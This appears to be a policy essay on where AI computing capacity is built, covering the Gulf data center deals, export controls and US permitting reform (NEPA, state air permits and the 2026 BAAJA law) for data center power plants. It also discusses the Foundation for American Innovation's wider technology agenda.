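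China could still gain in relative terms. In 2025 it had about 14 per cent of advanced AI computing, and the United States had about 75 per cent. If a tenth of the world's compute had gone to the Gulf instead of the United States, the American share would be 65 per cent and China's would still be 14. If nobody had built that tenth, the American share would be 72 per cent and China's almost 16. The share on American soil is higher in the second case, but American companies would have less compute and China would be closer to catching up. Anyone mainly concerned with the balance with China should therefore prefer a cluster in Abu Dhabi to no cluster, provided the chips and weights stay secure.

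The Gulf projects depend on American export controls as well as on electricity. In 2023 the American government extended its chip restrictions to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule then capped the number of chips that many foreign data centers could receive, but the Trump administration rescinded it. The Institute for Progress had listed the risk of tighter controls as one reason for companies to build in the United States. A government that wanted to keep AI training at home could block chip exports to the Gulf. But if it did so during a power shortage, some of those chips would have no data center to go to, and chipmakers with unsold stock would have a stronger motive to lobby for sales to China.

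### Do foreign sites weaken American control?

Critics of the Gulf deals reply that Washington can lose control of computing power even if China gains no data centers. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* argues that the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are not reliable allies and should not receive large shares of the world's compute. Export controls give Washington most of its bargaining power before the chips ship. Afterwards, it can threaten to withhold newer chips or software, but the host country already has the machines. Brookings draws an imperfect comparison with Taiwan, where the concentration of chipmaking has left the United States dependent on a place it may have to help defend.

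The Middle East Institute (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that data centers with American chips, cloud platforms and security rules would spread American standards through the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. The institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) describes the Gulf becoming a third global center of compute, aligned with American companies and able to outgrow China's exports of AI infrastructure. Trump administration officials also feared that the Emirates would turn to Chinese suppliers if refused American chips. That threat looks weak while China makes so few chips, but would become more serious if Chinese output grew.

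Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rely less on the Gulf and more on a loose coalition of democracies. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate and Australia has sun, and spreading sites among them would make the network harder to disable. With India included, the coalition generates more electricity than China. But data center projects take about 40 months in South Korea and 42 in Germany, so allies would need to build much faster before they could relieve an American shortage.

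Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, suggests deciding which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and under what conditions. A company might accept the risk of keeping a released model's weights in Finland to serve European customers, but train its newest model in Texas. Under such a policy, an American power shortage would threaten security mainly if it pushed the training of new models abroad.

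## How the argument leads to permitting reform and fits FAI's technology policy

Heatmap reports that many developers plan to power their American data centers with large on-site gas plants because grid connections are hard to get. Hochman's proposals would speed up some of the approvals these plants need, but NEPA reform, his best-known proposal, affects fewer of them than its prominence in the debate suggests.

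### The approvals for a gas plant

NEPA may not apply to a 500-megawatt gas plant that a company builds next to its data center, on private land and with private money. The law covers only a "major Federal action", meaning something that a federal agency does, funds or approves. A state air permit doesn't count, even though it enforces a federal law. NEPA could apply if the company leased federal land, took a large federal loan or had to fill a wetland, which requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. It would also normally apply to a new interstate pipeline built to bring the gas.

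The air permit is harder to avoid. Under New Source Review, the Clean Air Act's permit program for new sources of pollution, the company must have a permit before it starts building. Plants with emissions above certain thresholds need a "major source" permit, which involves an extensive and sometimes costly review. Smaller plants can get a "minor source" permit faster. Rives (2026) reports in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that data centers and their power suppliers often rely on these minor-source permits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published advice on how to avoid the major-source requirements, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*. A 500-megawatt plant would usually be too large to avoid these requirements.

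Interconnection is necessary only if the plant or the data center joins the grid. A plant that serves only the data center can skip the queue, and EPA (2026) issued guidance in July that such "islanded" plants are also exempt from the Clean Air Act's Acid Rain Program. But many companies want on-site power only until they can connect to the grid. In Covington, Georgia, for example, a supplier planned to power a data center with 33 gas generators, totaling 90 megawatts, until its expected grid connection.

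### Hochman's changes to NEPA

Hochman explained his plan for NEPA in *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), a collection that Kelvin Yu, Santi Ruiz and colleagues edited for FAI and three other organisations. He also drafted a memorandum that the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, could send to federal agencies. He argued that no new law was necessary because Congress had already narrowed NEPA's key terms in 2023 and President Trump had ended the council's power to issue binding rules.

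His first change would reduce the number of projects that NEPA covers. A project would need a review only if the federal agency had real discretion over it and was substantially involved in it. Substantial involvement means paying about 25 per cent or more of the cost, supplying essential expertise or control, or using a federal power such as eminent domain, the compulsory purchase of land. A $1 billion gas plant with a $200 million federal grant would fall below the funding benchmark. A wetland permit alone would probably not require a review. The criteria don't mention leases of federal land, so it's unclear how they would apply to data centers there.

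The second change is to categorical exclusions, which let types of project that normally do little harm skip detailed study. Hochman would exclude any type if more than 70 per cent of past projects received a finding of no significant impact. He notes that 95 to 99 per cent of environmental assessments, the shorter kind of NEPA study, end in such a finding, so nearly everything that now gets an assessment could qualify. But some of those findings may depend on precautions that developers agreed to during the assessment, and at the 70 per cent threshold, three in ten projects would have had significant effects. Hochman would have agencies screen for unusual circumstances, such as critical habitat, to catch these cases. He would also automatically exclude projects under five acres, expansions of less than 20 per cent and development on previously disturbed land, which could include gas plants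 on old coal sites.

Finally, Hochman would require a full environmental impact statement only for effects that have a substantial chance of occurring, are directly caused by the federal action, and are the lead agency's legal responsibility. An agency approving a pipeline would then have little reason to study pollution from the power plant it supplies if another agency regulates that plant.

None of these changes would save time for the plant on private land, because NEPA doesn't apply to it. They would help more with pipelines, transmission lines across federal land, and nuclear reactors, which need a federal licence.

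### What Congress passed

Congress has since changed the law. On December 18, 2025, the House voted 221 to 196 to pass the SPEED Act, which would have changed NEPA's review standards and limited lawsuits (Bloomberg Government, *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate*, 2025). The bill did not become law. Four senators instead negotiated a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (Portuondo, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, 2026).

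Any published comment by Hochman on the SPEED Act is hard to find. His known contribution was to the FREEDOM Act, whose drafters had been in talks with FAI, according to Heatmap. Part of BAAJA shares that bill's purpose. As introduced, BAAJA limited agencies' authority over permits in order to prevent political abuse, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026).

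The new law's biggest changes are to lawsuits over environmental reviews. Opponents used to have six years to challenge a review, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the project's approval and stop construction. They now have 150 days, only people who commented during the review can sue, and the court can only send the review back for correction, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). For a company waiting for gas, this removes the risk that a court will halt a half-built pipeline. BAAJA also curtails a provision that some Democratic governors had used to block pipelines, and includes measures on the interconnection queue. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so it is too early to measure how much time the law saves.

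### State air permits

States issue more than 75 per cent of the permits that federal law authorises, according to *The State Permitting Playbook* (2024) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). If so, changing only federal procedure would miss most of these permits, including the gas plant's air permit. FAI, where Hochman led infrastructure work, therefore wrote recommendations for individual states. The first playbook, published in November 2024, covered 32 states that had supported regulatory reform. A year later, FAI's *State Permitting Playbook* (2025) added 17 more, leaving only California without its own chapter. The playbooks cover the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, and state laws on environmental review and endangered species.

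In May 2026 EPA proposed redefining "begin actual construction" so that work on parts that emit nothing could start before a company receives its New Source Review air permit, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* lists concrete pads, utility connections and some buildings among these parts. Virginia issued similar guidance for minor permits in January, according to Truthout, so a state can sometimes act without waiting for EPA.

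Jones (2026) reports in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* that EPA's guidance for data centers was in effect in mid-October, but its proposed rules were not yet final. Hochman does not appear to have commented on the May proposal.

An example with invented numbers shows how much time the rule could save. The permit takes 12 months, site work takes 8, and installing and testing the turbines takes 6. The company orders the turbines on the first day and can't install them without the permit.

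| Months until the plant runs | Turbines arrive in month 12 | Turbines arrive in month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit first, then site work | 26 | 42 |
| Site work while waiting for the permit | 18 | 42 |
| Permit in 6 months, then site work | 20 | 42 |

If the turbines arrive early, EPA's proposal saves eight months and a faster state agency saves six. If the turbines take three years, neither saves any time, except for a company that won't order turbines until it has its permit. That company would wait 54 months with a 12-month permit and 48 months with a 6-month one.

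### Turbines, reactors and public money

The right-hand column of the table is the main difficulty for anyone who blames permits for delays in American power projects. Latitude Media reports that Earthjustice and the League of Conservation Voters, two environmental groups that opposed the SPEED Act, call it a "persistent myth" that NEPA reviews are the primary cause of permitting delays. They have a point about gas plants on private land, but their argument is weaker against reforming state air permits, which nearly all such plants need.

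A shortage of large turbines can also make permits more important, because companies turn to smaller units they can get sooner. In January 2026, EPA reduced permit obligations for some of these smaller units, including turbines with "temporary" permits, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026).

Hochman has not published an answer on turbines, but for nuclear power he wants public finance as well as faster permits. In a May 2025 Washington Post op-ed, he predicted that nuclear power would suffer most from the House bill's cuts to loans and tax credits. In June, his name was on a coalition letter supporting tax credits and loans for baseload plants, which run around the clock.

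Reactors depend on cheap finance because they take so long to build. Suppose one costs $10 billion and the developer borrows the money evenly over eight years, so that the average dollar accrues interest for four years before the plant earns anything. Simple interest would add $3.6 billion to the cost at 9 per cent, but $2 billion at 5 per cent. A federal loan at the lower rate would save $1.6 billion, even if every permit took as long as before.

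Hochman's support for public finance strengthens his case because it covers projects that would not get built through permitting reform alone. It also limits the deregulation he can offer. A federal loan for half the cost of a gas plant would exceed his own 25 per cent benchmark, so the plant might need a NEPA review that it could have avoided with private money.

### Health and public participation

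The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, opposes EPA's May proposal. In *Clean Air Act Rollback Proposal Would Harm People's Health*, NRDC advocate Isabel Friedman argues that the public would lose the chance to comment before construction, and that regulators would find it much harder to refuse a permit once a company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Her example is Stratos, a 9-gigawatt data center planned in Utah that would nearly double the state's peak electricity demand. It would probably burn gas, which produces pollutants linked to asthma, heart disease and early death.

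EPA replies that pollution limits stay the same and only the order of the steps changes. That answers part of the objection, because a plant would still need its permit before it could run. It doesn't answer the concern about pressure on regulators, who decide where a plant may go as well as how much it may emit, because moving a finished site is far more expensive than moving a planned one.

The Covington case gives some evidence for both sides. Georgia's regulators issued a stop-work order in July 2026 after learning that the supplier was installing gas generators without a permit, so the money already spent didn't prevent them from acting. But they found out because local activists took photographs. The activists had begun investigating after the state posted a notice of the project, as federal law required. EPA has proposed ending the federal requirement for public notice and hearings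 on minor permits. Ohio told the agency that it could continue its own 30-day comment period under the new rule, but other states could drop theirs.

Hochman doesn't seem to have answered NRDC. FAI says in both playbooks that states can simplify permits "without compromising environmental protections". His NEPA memorandum suggests a more specific reply. It would stop agencies from treating an effect as significant if another law already regulates it. On that view, agencies needn't examine a gas plant's emissions under NEPA because the Clean Air Act controls them. That is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but it relies on strong Clean Air Act permits, and NRDC's complaint is that EPA is weakening them.

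Utah also shows a problem with leaving protection to the states. In March 2026 its governor signed a law that bars certain state environmental rules, including rules on air quality, from being stricter than federal ones. If EPA allows earlier construction, Utah may be unable to refuse it.

### Household bills and local opposition

Many voters worry that they will pay for the power lines and plants that data centers need. BAAJA's sponsors tried to address this worry in the law, which assigns large computing customers the transmission costs that utilities incur for them, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, said data centers would pay "their fair share" of grid upgrades, as Daly (2026) reports in *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill*.

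Charging data centers for transmission solves only part of the problem. If they increased demand in a region by 10 per cent and the wholesale price rose from 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year could pay $100 more, even if the data centers had paid for every new line. More power plants would bring the price down again, which supports Hochman's reforms, but neither he nor FAI appears to have addressed household bills directly.

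Local opposition already disrupted 75 data centers worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, counting delays as well as cancellations, according to a Data Center Watch estimate that Rives cites. Faster reviews could make the opposition worse if residents conclude that the government is hiding projects from them. Axios raises this danger in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026), and PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026) describes a backlash that transformed the midterm elections. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

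Hochman supports using federal land to get around county moratoriums, but this moves the dispute to Congress. *Senate passes landmark permitting deal* (Portuondo and Cruz 2026) reports that during the BAAJA debate, Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon demanded a vote on banning data centers from public lands. Hochman has published no detailed answer to the moratoriums. His playbooks are for state legislators, who could in principle limit what counties may forbid, but would have to defend that to the same voters.

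### FAI's wider technology policy

Hammond credited Hochman's ideas on permitting and federal land in his July 2025 post on the AI Action Plan for the Foundation for American Innovation. Those ideas are one part of the larger programme he supports in the post. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, an executive order from the same month directed agencies to speed up approvals for data centers needing more than 100 megawatts for AI, and for the gas turbines, reactors and other plants that supply them.

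One of Hammond's arguments would support permitting reform even if AI companies found all the electricity they wanted. He argues that the United States has come to specialise in knowledge work such as software, law and finance, which AI is most likely to disrupt. He expects the gains from AI to go to countries that can use it in factories, energy and transport. Unless Washington deregulates these industries, he warns, American "innovation in bits" could become Chinese "innovation in atoms".

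FAI supports some regulation. Hammond calls for basic monitoring of the leading AI labs and says they should not be able to withhold or delay security information that the government needs. He also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China, including technology that verifies a chip's location to make smuggling harder. He criticised the Action Plan for having no strategy against AI-enabled surveillance by the government.

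Hammond also wants the United States to export "full-stack" packages of American chips, models and software, so that other countries depend on American technology rather than Chinese. This is in some tension with the wish to keep computing at home, since chips installed abroad can't also be used in American data centers.

The conflict is more serious if chips run out before power does. If American companies own 10 million chips but have electricity for only 8 million, they can send 2 million abroad without losing any computing at home. Permitting reform, Hochman's part of the programme, would make the conflict worse if it provided power for all 10 million, because each exported chip would then mean one fewer running in the United States, unless chipmakers could increase production.

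The government could reduce this conflict by treating different kinds of computing differently, as Brookings suggests, and keeping training chips in the United States until American sites had enough. It could also accept the loss to keep customers away from Chinese suppliers. In his post, Hammond supports both exports and domestic construction but doesn't say which should come first when there are too few chips for both.
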